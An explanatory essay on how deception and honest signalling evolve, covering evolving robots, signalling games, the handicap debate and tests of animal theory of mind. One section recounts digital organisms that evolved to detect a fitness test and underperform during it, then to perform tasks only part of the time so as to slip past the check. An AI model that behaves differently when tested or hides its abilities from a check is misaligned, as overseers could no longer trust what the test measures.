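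I = (1.386 − 1.280) / 1.386 ≈ 0.08.

With an index of 0.08, a robot that drove towards the brightest quarter would be heading for the food 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if it chose at random. Even a small index can therefore be enough for selection to favour attraction to light.

The index measures how predictable the food's direction is, but not whether the light points towards it. If the proportions were reversed, so that the food was in the darkest quarter 40 per cent of the time, the index would still be 0.08. A population of robots that lured others away from food could have the same index as one that guided them to it. The measurements of attraction help distinguish the two cases, because robots should evolve to avoid blue light if it reliably points away from food.

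### Going dark near the food

In the main experiment, the robots' genomes controlled their lights as well as their movement, so the differences from the random-light version arose because the lights could evolve.

| Generation | What happened when the lights could evolve |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Robots lit up about half of the time everywhere |
| 16 | Information about the food peaked at 0.12 |
| After 22 | There was less information than in the random-light experiment |
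| 36 | Attraction to blue light stopped rising and began to fall |
| 46 | The steep fall in information, which began in generation 16, ended |
| After 52 | Robots lit up less near food than near poison |
| 200 | The decline in attraction ended |
| 500 | Robots were still slightly attracted to blue light |

The peak of 0.12 would correspond, for example, to the food being in the brightest quarter 47 per cent of the time and in the others 28, 17 and 8 per cent of the time. At that point, robots that lit up while feeding tended to attract competitors, so robots whose genomes kept them darker near the food did better and left more copies of those genomes.

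Attraction to the light continued to rise for about 20 generations after the information began to fall. This makes sense because even a declining cue is worth following while it is better than nothing. Attraction then declined, averaging 0.06 from generation 36 to the end. In the random-light experiment, where the robots couldn't hide information, attraction kept increasing.

These results help answer a question the 2007 study left open: whether the robots falsified a food signal or suppressed it. The robots began by lighting up half of the time everywhere, then used their lights less, with the largest decrease near the food. By the end, they were lit only about an eighth of the time there. The difference in lighting between food and poison therefore arose mainly because the robots suppressed their light at the food, although going dark could still mislead a robot that had come to expect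 light there.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' stories whose many co-authors include Mitri and Keller, reports that competing robots evolved to signal at the poison instead. The 2009 measurements don't rule out that individual robots did this, but they don't show that it was the general pattern. The collection also mentions robots that still lit up after finding food but drove behind the food source, where others couldn't see them. Its only source is a personal communication, so there is no way to tell how common this was.

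### Why the lights never went out completely

Selection did not eliminate lighting up near food, though one might expect it to if the behaviour brings competitors and has no benefit. Instead, the level of information stabilised after about 50 to 100 generations.

Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback between senders and receivers. When light carries a lot of information, robots are strongly attracted to it, so a robot that shines while feeding soon attracts others, and selection against shining is strong. As fewer robots shine, the light becomes less informative and receivers become less attracted to it. The robots that still shine then lose little, so selection against them weakens. In the inequality above, B is zero for these robots, but r falls until rC is also close to zero.

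Meanwhile, mutation keeps producing robots that shine near food. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much difference the feedback can make. Let x be the share of robots that shine there, and let mutation turn a fraction μ of the dark robots into shining ones in each generation. If shining reduces a robot's success by a fraction s, then mutation adds about μ(1 − x) shining robots per generation and selection removes about sx(1 − x). These are equal when

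x = μ/s.

With μ = 0.002 and a constant s of 0.2, only 1 per cent of robots shine. If receivers pay less attention to a rarer cue, the harm from shining is smaller when fewer others shine. With s = 0.2x, where x is the fraction of robots that shine, the balance is at x = √(μ/0.2), or 10 per cent.

Information also persists because the robots still gather at the food. Suppose that five robots are at the food and lit 10 per cent of the time, while five others are spread over the rest of the arena and lit 30 per cent of the time. On average, 0.5 lights are on near the food and 1.5 elsewhere. But the area near the food is only about 2.4 per cent of the arena, so blue light is still about 14 times as dense there. The crowd's light can therefore reveal where the food is even when each robot lights up less often there than elsewhere.

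The evidence for the feedback is suggestive but not strong. Mitri and colleagues found that selection against shining near food tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, as their explanation requires. However, the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 replicates.

They also tested the role of mutation by reducing the rates of mutation and crossover a hundredfold after generation 250. They waited until then because populations with such low rates from the start had too little variation to evolve good foraging. In the last ten generations, robots shone near food 8 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent at the normal rates. Information and attraction did not change significantly. The researchers point out that the robots also became better at foraging, so more of them were near the food, which made up for each robot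 shining less often.

A drop of one third is small for a hundredfold change in the mutation rate. In the simple model, the share of shining robots would eventually fall to a hundredth of its earlier value if s were constant, and to a tenth with the feedback. The drop may look small partly because the average combines very different populations. At the lower mutation rate, the standard deviation was 0.24 and the mean was only 0.08. If this describes the spread among the 20 replicates, as the paper's methods indicate, then at least one population must have kept its lights on most of the time near food, while low mutation nearly eliminated the light in most of the others. The near-absence of light in most populations makes it harder to explain why attraction to it did not fall, although a harmless old response could also persist for longer when mutations are rare.

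With normal mutation, the robots in the final populations varied widely. Mitri and colleagues examined all 200,000 robots from the last ten generations. Of these, 61.5 per cent never lit up near the food, 11.2 per cent did so more than half of the time, and the rest did so occasionally. Their responses to blue light also differed: 32.6 per cent tended to move away from it, while 36.1 per cent were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. The population therefore still gave away some information about where the food was.

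Mitri and colleagues suggest that weak selection of this kind could help explain why signalling often varies so much within a species when senders and receivers have conflicting interests. They also note that some cues can't be fully suppressed. A small rodent can move more carefully and avoid noisy ground, but it can't cross a forest floor silently.

The Hawaiian crickets suppressed their signal more completely than the robots did. At three of the sites that Rayner and colleagues surveyed, singing males have been absent for several years. A single mutation can silence a male completely, which makes full suppression easier, but the flies may be just as important. Recorded song still attracted flies at all three sites, although flies that depended on the local crickets should have died out or stopped following song once those crickets fell silent. The flies may live on other species of singing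 cricket or come in from elsewhere. In either case, a male that began to sing again would still be in danger.

### Digital organisms that stopped reproducing when tested

Lehman and colleagues also report a case in which the unwanted receiver was the experimenter's own test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing resources. An organism that performed certain tasks ran its code faster and so reproduced faster. Ofria wanted to prevent such improvements so that he could study how organisms cope with harmful mutations.

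Ofria therefore made the system pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment. If it reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Reproduction rates stayed constant at first, but later rose again. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. A mutant that did this passed the test and then reproduced quickly among the others.

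When Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. Reproduction rates still kept rising, because organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. If an organism performs a task with probability q, it passes the test unnoticed with probability 1 − q and later benefits from the task a fraction q of the time. The product q(1 − q) is largest when q is one half, which is also the example Lehman and colleagues give.

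This is an anecdote, not a full experimental report. The stories in the collection were chosen from 90 submissions because they were surprising, and there is no data on how often the organisms evolved to evade the test. But the mechanism is simple and doesn't require any organism to know it is being tested. The system deleted fast mutants only if their speed showed in the test, so the others survived. Unlike the robots' competitors, the test did not become less responsive as the organisms hid more. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

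## What makes evolved signals honest?

The robots that turned off their lights near the food kept competitors away. In the same arena, groups of cloned robots evolved to use their lights to help one another find the food. A signal is honest when the receiver's usual response to it suits the circumstances. Selection can keep signals honest in at least three ways. The sender may benefit from informing the receiver, a false signal may harm its sender more than it helps, or receivers may punish known cheats or stop responding to them.

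### When it pays to help a competitor

A robot that shines at the food loses points if newcomers push it away. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how selection can favour such a behaviour. A gene for shining can lower the score of the robot that carries it and still spread, provided that the robots it helps carry the same gene more often than the average robot does. Hamilton's condition is

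rB > C,

where r is the relatedness of sender and receivers, B is the total benefit to the receivers, and C is the cost to the sender. (The letters had other meanings in the earlier inequality about hiding information.)

Suppose that a robot loses 1 unit through crowding when it shines, while the others gain 3 units in total. If they are all clones, the gene for shining gains 3 units for the 1 it loses. If they are unrelated, the others are no more likely than average to carry the gene, so their gains don't help it spread. Between these extremes, selection favors shining when 3r is greater than 1, where r is relatedness, so relatedness must exceed one third.

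### Robots at five levels of relatedness

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (published online in 2010), Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested the effect of relatedness in finer steps than the four treatments of 2007. They used groups of eight robots, only six of which could fit at the food. Selection was always individual, and the best 160 of 800 robots became parents.

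The researchers defined relatedness as the probability that a receiver is the sender's clone, and varied it by changing the mix of genomes in each group. For example, suppose a group has six clones and two other robots, and a sender and a receiver are chosen at random. The sender is one of the clones with probability 6/8, and the receiver is then another of them with probability 5/7. Multiplying the two gives a relatedness of 0.54. The last column below shows the result of applying the invented costs and benefits above to each level of relatedness.

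| Relatedness | Group of eight | Net gain from shining (3r − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Eight different genomes | −1 |
| 0.25 | Three clones, three of a second kind, two of a third | −0.25 |
| 0.54 | Six clones and two others | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | Seven clones and one other | 1.25 |
| 1 | Eight clones | 2 |

At each level, 30 separate populations evolved for 500 generations. The researchers measured reliability with the index they had used for information in 2009, except that they left out moments when a robot saw no blue light.

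Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58). Relatedness statistically accounted for about a third of the variation in reliability, so populations with the same relatedness still differed a good deal. Performance also rose with relatedness (correlation 0.64), although robots did no better at a relatedness of 1 than at 0.75.

To check whether related robots performed better for reasons unrelated to their lights, Mitri and colleagues repeated the experiment with robots that couldn't see blue light. The correlation between relatedness and performance was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. This is good evidence that relatedness improved performance mainly through signalling.

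Unrelated robots that could see the light performed worse than blind ones, and their lights were less reliable. The researchers attribute both differences to information suppression, as in the 2009 experiment. Suppression explains the lower reliability but doesn't fully explain the worse performance, because blind robots couldn't use the information either. Perhaps the robots that could see were sometimes drawn to lights in the wrong place.

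### Why counting signals is misleading

Biologists often measure honesty by how often animals signal, because they can't easily measure what receivers perceive. This measure failed in the robots. The total time that robots spent shining did not correlate significantly with relatedness, because related robots shone more near the food but less near the poison and elsewhere.

Suppose two groups of robots each spend half their time at the food. Robots in the first group have their lights on half the time wherever they are, while those in the second turn them on only at the food. Both groups are lit for half of the trial, but the second group's lights are a much better guide to the food.

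Populations of unrelated robots that shone their lights more performed worse (correlation −0.49), while populations of clones that did so performed better (0.88). At the three intermediate levels of relatedness, there was no significant relationship. A researcher who only counted flashes could therefore reach different conclusions about whether signalling helps, depending on how closely related the robots were.

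Reliability predicted performance better than the frequency of shining did, and was strongly correlated with performance at every level of relatedness above zero. But when the researchers deducted 0.04 points for each step that a robot shone, reliability lost most of this advantage. The frequency of shining then rose with relatedness and predicted performance about as well as reliability did at every level except zero.

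Mitri and colleagues cite studies in which barn swallow chicks begged less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels gave more alarm calls when relatives were nearby. Researchers have taken both patterns as signs of honesty. A chick that begs louder takes food from its nest-mates, but a squirrel's alarm call mainly helps others, so chicks help relatives by signalling less and squirrels by signalling more.

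### When relatives are also rivals

Relatedness doesn't favour honesty if the relatives that benefit then displace other relatives. In experiments, tomato plants produced more defensive enzymes when caterpillars infested another tomato plant connected to them by root fungi. The infested plant may be warning its neighbours, but Scott, Kiers and West (2025) found in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* that such a warning would rarely be stable.

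In one model, plants live in patches with room for a fixed number of adults. If few young plants move to other patches, neighbours are closely related, but they also compete for the same places. If a warning helps a plant's relatives produce three more young in a full patch, these displace three others that are about as closely related to the sender. The benefit cancels out, and signalling still reduces the sender's own fitness.

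The robots avoided this problem because the program ranked all 800 together and distributed the selected genomes among new groups. When a robot helped a clone in its group, the clone's extra offspring were not especially likely to displace the sender's other relatives. In other versions of the plant model, honest warnings can evolve if plants direct them at relatives, or if the receivers are closely related to the sender but compete with plants that aren't. Scott and colleagues think the second situation may be rare among real plants, and researchers still debate whether plants can direct warnings at relatives.

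In the model, false warnings can also spread at first because they make competitors waste resources on defence. But selection then favours plants that ignore the warnings, so the deception doesn't last.

Sender and receiver can also share an interest without being related. A fungus that connects plants gets carbon from them, and healthier plants can supply more. In one model, selection can favour a fungus that detects an attack on one plant and warns the others. It never favours false alarms, because these would weaken the plants that supply the fungus. Whether fungi do this in nature is unknown. The plants might instead be responding to a cue that an injured plant can't suppress.

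### When a false signal costs too much

An unrelated sender with conflicting interests may still signal honestly if it would lose more by lying than it could gain. In the earlier courtship example from Shea and colleagues, senders lose something by lying, but not enough to prevent it.

A male gains 2 if a female accepts him and 1 if she refuses. A female gains 2 by mating with a high-quality male, 0 by mating with a low-quality one, and 1 by refusing. A quarter of the males are high-quality. Signalling lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 0.25 and a low-quality male's by 0.5. Females always refuse males that don't signal.

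If females accepted every signaller, a low-quality male would get 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 by bluffing and only 1 by staying silent, so all the low-quality males should bluff. Only a quarter of signallers would then be high-quality, and a female would average 0.5 by accepting one. She would do better to refuse, so complete trust can't last.

There is a balance at which neither side can do better by changing. Let x be the share of low-quality males that bluff. The probability that a signaller is high-quality is

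0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75x).

A female does equally well by accepting or refusing when this probability is one half, since she then averages 1 either way. That happens when x is one third.

Let a be the probability that a female accepts a signaller. A low-quality male gets 1 + a − 0.5 on average if he bluffs and 1 if he stays silent. These payoffs are equal when a = 0.5. A high-quality male then gets 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 on average by signalling, so he should always signal.

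Of every 100 males, 25 are high-quality and signal, 25 are low-quality and bluff, and 50 are low-quality and stay silent. Females accept half of the signallers, and on average half of those they accept are bluffers. The same signal is therefore sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. Shea and colleagues call a bluff deception only if the female accepts the male. Otherwise, they call it attempted deception.

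Frequency dependence maintains the mixture. If more males bluff, females do better by refusing, which removes the benefit of bluffing. The benefit returns when fewer males bluff, because females then do better by accepting. No individual needs to randomise, because the proportions would be the same if a third of low-quality males always bluffed and the rest never did.

If bluffing lowers a male's payoff by 0.9 instead of 0.5, a third of low-quality males still bluff at equilibrium, because that share depends only on the females' payoffs and on how many males are high-quality. The larger loss instead raises the share of signallers that females accept to 90 per cent. Bluffing disappears only when the loss exceeds 1, the most a male can gain from it.

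Females also gain nothing from the signal at this balance, although it is reliable enough to get a response half of the time. They average a payoff of 1, the same as they would get by refusing everyone, so only the high-quality males benefit.

*Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) argues that partly honest communication is at least as plausible as costly, fully honest communication, because it doesn't require significant costs. In the courtship example, costs of 0.05 and 0.1 would be enough to sustain partial honesty, although females would then accept only one signaller in ten. Full honesty can require much higher costs. In Maynard Smith's model of a child that signals how much help it needs, described in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, complete honesty is stable only if the signal is relatively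 costly for the child.

Honest signaling may be hard to reach even if it would be stable once reached. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner studied a model in which job applicants use education to signal their ability to employers. Full honesty was unlikely to emerge under two standard descriptions of how populations change, but partly honest mixtures played an important role.

### Must honest signals be costly?

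The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that displays such as the peacock's train are reliable because they are a burden. A male that survives with such a handicap demonstrates his quality. Zahavi later argued that signals have to be wasteful and extended this "handicap principle" to all animal communication.

Many biologists doubted the handicap principle until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said confirmed it. In the model, males choose how strongly to signal, and a stronger signal reduces a low-quality male's chances of survival more than a high-quality male's. The principle then became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals.

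Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. In the model, males stay honest because a low-quality male would suffer extra harm if he exaggerated, not because of the harm that honest males actually suffer from signalling. Honest males invest only as much in the signal as benefits them, so their investment is efficient rather than wasteful.

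A cost to honest senders is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, as the courtship example shows. Suppose that the signal is free for high-quality males but would cost the others 1.5. A bluffer would get at most 0.5, compared with 1 for staying silent, so no low-quality male should bluff. The signal is then completely honest, even though the males who send it bear no cost. Now suppose that it costs every male 0.9. If females accept signallers, high- and low-quality males each gain 0.1 by signalling, so all of them should signal, and females learn nothing about quality from the signal.

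Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the point more generally. In their model, a sender asks for an amount z of some resource, such as food from a parent, and the receiver does best to give an amount ẑ. In the version where costs and benefits simply add up, the sender's fitness near that point is approximately

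B + D − ε(z − ẑ)².

Here B is the benefit of receiving ẑ. D is the effect of the honest signal itself on the sender, which is negative if the signal is costly. The positive number ε measures how quickly fitness falls when the sender asks for more or less than ẑ. The expression is largest when z equals ẑ, whatever the value of D, because D changes the fitness of every request by the same amount. The last term discourages exaggeration, so an honest signal can be costly, free or even beneficial in itself.

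This is a strong argument against the claim that honest signals must be costly, but it doesn't show that they usually have no cost. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that honest signals will be costly if, as is commonly assumed, stronger signals always cost more and the lowest-quality senders don't signal and have no signaling cost. These assumptions may be realistic for some animals. The model also covers only honest outcomes, so it can't predict whether a population will reach one or end up with a partly dishonest one.

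Part of the dispute is about the word "handicap". Some biologists now use it to mean only that low-quality senders would lose more fitness than high-quality ones by sending the same signal, which is the condition in Grafen's model. Critics accept that this condition can keep signals honest, but object to calling it a handicap. They would still disagree with anyone who, like Zahavi, expects honest signals to be wasteful.

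The evidence favours the critics on waste. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the peacock's train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster. These findings don't show that a long train helps a peacock fly, since healthier males might both grow longer trains and take off faster. But they fit the idea that high-quality males can produce the signal with little loss of fitness.

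Honest microbes can have the same advantage. Some release chemicals that others use to detect whether enough cooperators are nearby. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* models cooperators that give off a basic signal without losing fitness, and liars that lose fitness by producing it. Liars remained extremely rare, and appeared only when signalling and responding both reduced fitness very little.

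Signalling costs may also matter only when sender and receiver have conflicting interests. In a commentary on an experiment with birds, Számadó and Penn report that costs kept the birds honest in that case, but had no effect on honesty when sender and receiver shared an interest. The cost was extra flights that the receivers couldn't see, which counts against Zahavi's view that a signal has to be visibly costly or wasteful to be convincing.

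### How honest does a signal have to be?

*Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size* (Pisanski and Reby, 2021) states the common view that signals have to be honest on average, because receivers would otherwise stop responding. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) denies that signals have to be honest on average. The disagreement depends partly on what "on average" means. If it means that most signals are true, the claim is wrong, since fleeing from alarms can benefit receivers even when only 1 per cent are true. If it means that responding has to benefit receivers on average, the claim is much more plausible, although receivers can keep responding for a while after it has stopped being useful.

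### Receivers that punish or ignore cheats

Punishment can deter cheats even when a signal takes little effort to produce, because only cheats are punished. In the courtship example, suppose that producing the signal does a male no harm, but that other males attack a bluffer with probability p and cause harm H. A bluffer then loses more than it gains on average if pH is greater than 1. If the chance of an attack is one in four, the harm would have to be greater than 4.

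But punishment is harder to explain than ignoring a known cheat. An animal that attacks a cheat may get hurt, while others share the benefit of more reliable signals. Ignoring the cheat avoids both a fight and a useless response.

Receivers can penalise a cheat only if they recognise individual senders, or at least types of sender, and meet them again. Suppose that a sender gains 3 units of food from a false alarm, but the listener then ignores its calls, so the sender loses 0.5 units at each later meeting. The false alarm benefits the sender overall if the two meet fewer than six more times. This could help explain why Siberian jays trust former companions more than intruders. The Lausanne robots couldn't recognise one another, so they couldn't penalise a particular cheat.

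Deceiving a wary receiver can also require abilities that themselves reduce the deceiver's payoff. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, modelled players whose greater mental ability reduces their payoff but sometimes lets them mislead opponents about their intentions. In games where players can also punish one another, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This is the lowest value, across all levels of ability, of the payoff lost to the extra ability divided by the chance that it deceives the simplest opponent. For example, an ability that reduces payoff by 0.2 and works half of the time has a ratio of 0.4.

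Receivers can also discount a suspicious signal without ignoring it. Pisanski and Reby asked 20 men and 20 women to pronounce vowels normally, and then while trying to sound larger or smaller. The deception was deliberate, but this let the researchers know which signals were false. When the speakers tried to sound larger, 97 listeners overestimated the men's height by an average of 3.4 centimetres and the women's by 1.9.

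The listeners then heard the same voices again and judged whether each speaker was exaggerating, understating or speaking honestly. They were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. But they had still been misled in the first task, when their estimates were least accurate for the deceptive voices that they later identified correctly.

In a second experiment, 98 new listeners judged whether each voice was deceptive just before estimating the speaker's height. Their errors for deceptive voices were about half as large as those in the first experiment, but exaggeration still made speakers seem taller.

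## How can deception without intent be told from planned deception?

Pisanski and Reby knew which of their recorded voices were deceptive because they had asked the speakers to exaggerate. Nobody can ask a monkey or a robot why it misled another, and a single false alarm looks much the same whether or not the deception was planned.

Misleading signals can arise in three ways, and the differences between them appear when circumstances change. A signal can evolve through selection across generations, as the hoverfly's stripes did. It can be learned within one life, when a behaviour that brought a reward becomes more frequent. Or the sender may plan it, using a model of what the receiver believes.

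| Source of the behaviour | The receiver stops responding | The setting is new | Misleading no longer benefits the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The sender carries on, and only later generations change | The usual trigger still produces the behaviour, even where it is useless | The sender carries on |
| Reward learning | The sender gives up after enough failures | The behaviour carries over to settings that resemble the old ones | The behaviour fades with experience |
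| Planning | The sender can stop before its first failure, if it knows why the receiver won't respond | The sender may find a new way to mislead at the first attempt | The sender stops once it sees that there is nothing to gain |

Suppose a monkey gives false alarm calls around food, and researchers replace its usual rival with a deaf one. If the monkey inherited the habit, it keeps calling. If it learned that calling brings food, it keeps calling until enough calls have failed. If it plans its deception and has noticed that the rival can't hear, it doesn't call at all. The first trial in a new situation is therefore the most informative, because the sender hasn't yet been able to learn from the results.

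These predictions have exceptions. Selection can build in some flexibility, as in the hog-nosed snake, which feigns death only after its threat display has failed. A learner may respond correctly to a new situation because it resembles an old one, and a person who can plan may lie out of habit. Researchers also need to know what the sender has experienced, which is easy with a robot and very hard with a wild bird.

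### Robots with no room for beliefs

The Lausanne robots of 2007 are the easiest case, because ten inputs and their fixed weights fully determined how a robot used its light. If one competitor had just come from the food and another had never found it, a planner would treat them differently, since a misleading light is much more likely to fool the second. But if the two looked the same to the robot's camera, all ten inputs would be the same, and the robot would use its light in the same way.

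The robot's brief memory of food or poison doesn't show whether its deception was planned. Its weights stayed the same throughout its life, so it couldn't learn from failure, and its misleading behaviour could only have come from selection.

This argument works because the network is so small. A larger network might have room for a model of what others believe, but that wouldn't show that it contains one.

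### What does a drongo need to understand?

A drongo can change its call within minutes, so it isn't just repeating a fixed signal. *The Bird That Cries Wolf Changes Its Lies* (Yong, 2014) reports that some scientists have suggested that tactics like this require a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. A drongo that understood a babbler no longer believed its call would try another one.

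Nathan Emery, who studies animal intelligence, told Yong that a simple rule, which he calls "win-stay, lose-shift", could produce the same behaviour. Under this rule, the drongo gives its own alarm when it sees a babbler with food. If the babbler leaves, the drongo takes the food. If the babbler stays, the drongo tries a babbler's alarm, and so on.

Flower doubts that the birds "intentionally manipulate the minds of other animals". He thinks they probably repeat what has brought them food before and, when that fails, experiment or generalise from experience with other species. He also cautions that an animal can do something people had thought uniquely human without having human-like cognitive abilities.

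Drongos in the field switch calls more often after a failure, but both the rule and insight would produce this. A better test would let a drongo watch a babbler ignore another drongo's imitation of a starling. A drongo that tracks only its own successes would have no reason to avoid that call, whereas a drongo that understood what the babbler had learned would choose a different call. Even if the drongo avoided the call, it might be following a slightly richer rule about calls it has seen fail. Laura Kelley, who studies vocal mimicry, points out that nobody yet knows how drongos choose the call they switch to.

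### Are capuchins just stressed?

A capuchin's false alarm might not even be learned. The calls of nonhuman primates depend heavily on inborn links to emotional states. A low-ranking monkey beside food it can't reach might become stressed, and the stress might trigger the call.

Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann (2014) tested this in *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys* by measuring traces of stress hormones called glucocorticoids in the monkeys' droppings. In capuchins, these traces peak about two to four hours after a stressful event, so the researchers could link a sample to what the monkey had been doing earlier that day.

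Researchers studied two groups of monkeys at Iguazú, one in the winter of 2010 and the other in 2011, alternating ten-day periods with and without banana platforms. In the periods with platforms, they put the food on either one or two platforms or on four. They classed eight monkeys as frequent false callers and nine as infrequent ones, while 16 never gave a false alarm at the platforms.

If stress causes the calls, hormone levels should rise where false alarms do, particularly in the callers. All 17 callers gave false alarms at a higher rate at the platforms than elsewhere, and 15 of them did so more often when the food was on fewer platforms. But the hormones showed a different pattern:

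- Levels were lower when the monkeys had been feeding at platforms, averaging 627 nanograms per gram of dry droppings, compared with 1,173 in the periods without platforms. This comparison used 662 samples from 29 monkeys. Wheeler and colleagues think that the higher level reflects a shortage of natural food in winter.
- Levels were higher when the bananas were on fewer platforms, as the stress explanation predicts. However, this rise tended to be largest in monkeys that never gave false alarms, although the difference between the types of caller was not statistically significant.
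- For nine callers, the researchers compared samples that followed a false alarm with samples that followed a platform visit without one. Levels were higher after the false alarm in six monkeys and lower in three, again with no significant difference.

The comparison within the same nine monkeys is the most direct test but also the weakest. It had, on average, fewer than two samples per monkey that followed a false alarm, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Still, the results together make it unlikely that a surge of glucocorticoids sets off the calls.

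Wheeler and colleagues don't rule out every emotional explanation, noting that anxiety may be more closely linked to other hormones. They describe a call that emotion triggers automatically as zero-order intentional, meaning that it involves no intention. A caller with a first-order intention aims to change what others do, and one with a second-order intention aims to change what others believe. Planned deception is second-order, and Wheeler and colleagues consider it highly improbable in capuchins because the monkeys have shown little sign of attributing mental states to others.

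They think that if the calls involve any complex cognition, the most plausible explanation is that capuchins have learned that an alarm often leads to food. This also needs testing. Macaques and gibbons have learned to call for food rewards, but the macaques used a call they already associated with food. It is unclear whether a monkey can learn to use a predator alarm this way.

### Stories about clever primates

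Much of the case for planned deception in primates began with single observations. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten published a database of many of these in 1990. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* (Oesch, 2016) describes a chimpanzee that heard an aggressive rival approaching from behind. The chimpanzee changed the position of his lips until his fearful grin had gone, and only then turned round. In another report, a young baboon avoided an adult male's attack by staring as if it had seen a predator.

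The chimpanzee's behaviour makes sense if he knew that the grin would reveal his fear. But he might have learned from earlier fights that rivals attack when he grins, or his face might have relaxed for some other reason. A single observation can't distinguish these explanations, because the observer doesn't know the animal's history and can't repeat the event with one detail changed. For this reason, Wheeler and colleagues object that the anecdotes leave the mechanism unclear.

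Collecting more stories doesn't solve the problem if people record only the striking ones. Suppose frightened young baboons stare into the distance during 100 chases, and in five of them the pursuer happens to stop and look. An observer who writes down only those five will seem to have strong evidence of a trick, even if the staring had no effect on the pursuer.

Byrne and a colleague later found that observers had reported more tactical deception in primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain. This fits the idea that deception requires intelligence, but it doesn't show that the animals plan, since a larger brain might also help an animal learn useful rules faster. People may also be more inclined to see cunning in an ape than in a lemur.

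Still, the anecdotes were worth collecting, because most kinds of deception are rare and hard to study systematically. Anecdotes can't replace tests, but they can help researchers decide what to test.

### Jays, ravens and the peephole

Some of the best experiments on what animals understand about one another involve birds that hide food, because other birds steal it. A scrub jay that another bird has watched hiding food often moves the food later, when it is alone. The jay may realise that the watcher knows where the food is. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli favour another explanation, that the jay has learned to move food after being watched. According to *After 150 years of watching*, both explanations depend on the same kind of experience, probably of hiding food and losing it to thieves.

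Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, showed that even a simulated bird with no idea of what others know can behave like this. Their virtual jay had only one learned social rule, which was to hide food far from onlookers. The rest followed from stress and faulty memory:

1. An onlooker stresses the virtual jay, so it moves its food around more while hiding it.
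2. It then remembers many hiding places that are now empty.
3. When it returns alone, it searches some of these places and finds nothing.
4. These failures cause more stress, which makes it move its food again.

Like real jays, the virtual jay moved more food after being with an onlooker, especially a dominant one, and moved a larger share of the food that had been near the onlooker. The match is less impressive because the modellers adjusted three settings until the virtual birds performed similarly to the real ones. Van der Vaart and colleagues say their model shows that these results can be explained without a theory of mind, not that jays lack one.

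In earlier experiments, the bird hiding food had seen its competitor at some point, so it could have been responding to the direction of the competitor's gaze. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) therefore tested whether ravens would guard their food from a competitor they could hear but not see.

The experiment took place in two neighbouring rooms with windows between them. Each window had a wooden cover with a peephole one centimetre in radius. At first, ten ravens hid food with the peepholes closed. Either the covers were open and they could see other ravens next door, or the covers were closed and they could only hear them. When others could see them, the ravens finished hiding their food faster and went back less often to improve their hiding places.

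Each raven then learned to look through a peephole as a person hid cheese in the next room, where the bird could afterwards go and find it. One male was afraid of the peepholes, so the researchers left him out. In the test, the other nine hid food with the covers closed and one peephole open. No raven was in the next room, but a hidden loudspeaker played a raven's calls and the sound of flapping wings.

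The ravens hid their food significantly faster, and returned to improve the hiding places significantly less often, than when the covers and peepholes were closed. Neither measure differed significantly from when other ravens could see them. But there were only nine birds, and the difference in speed was fairly close to significant, so this doesn't establish that the two situations were the same to the ravens.

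Bugnyar and colleagues consider several simpler explanations. The sounds alone can't explain the change, since the ravens had also heard others when the peepholes were closed. If the recording had seemed strange, it should have made the birds generally cautious, but they still hid food and went back to look at it. They held back only from touching it, which could have given away the hiding place. Stress like the virtual jay's should lead to more hiding and more return visits, but the ravens returned to improve their hiding places less often.

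A learned rule is harder to rule out. The ravens may already have learned to hurry when there was an opening in the wall and another raven nearby, and an open peephole is a small opening. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes a stricter test that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes had proposed. Chimpanzees would first wear two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that looked different only in colour. They would then meet other chimpanzees wearing them. A chimpanzee could learn which colour blocks the view only by wearing the goggles itself, whereas a raven can see that an open peephole differs from a closed one without ever having looked through it. A comparison group that had never looked through an open peephole would have helped, but all nine ravens had done so.

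Bugnyar and colleagues rely on Whiten's criterion that an animal represents a mental state if it groups many different causes and effects under one internal code. If ten different cues each affected ten behaviours, separate rules would need 100 links, while a single internal state such as "another bird can see this" would need only 20. With two cues (an open window and an open peephole) and two behaviours, both arrangements need four, so the internal state is no simpler. The raven results still favour it because the ravens had never hidden food beside an open peephole before, and so had no chance to learn the links directly.

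Each peephole gave a view of only part of the room, but the ravens did not significantly prefer to hide items in the part that was out of view. On average, they hid 2.78 items out of view and 1.78 in view.

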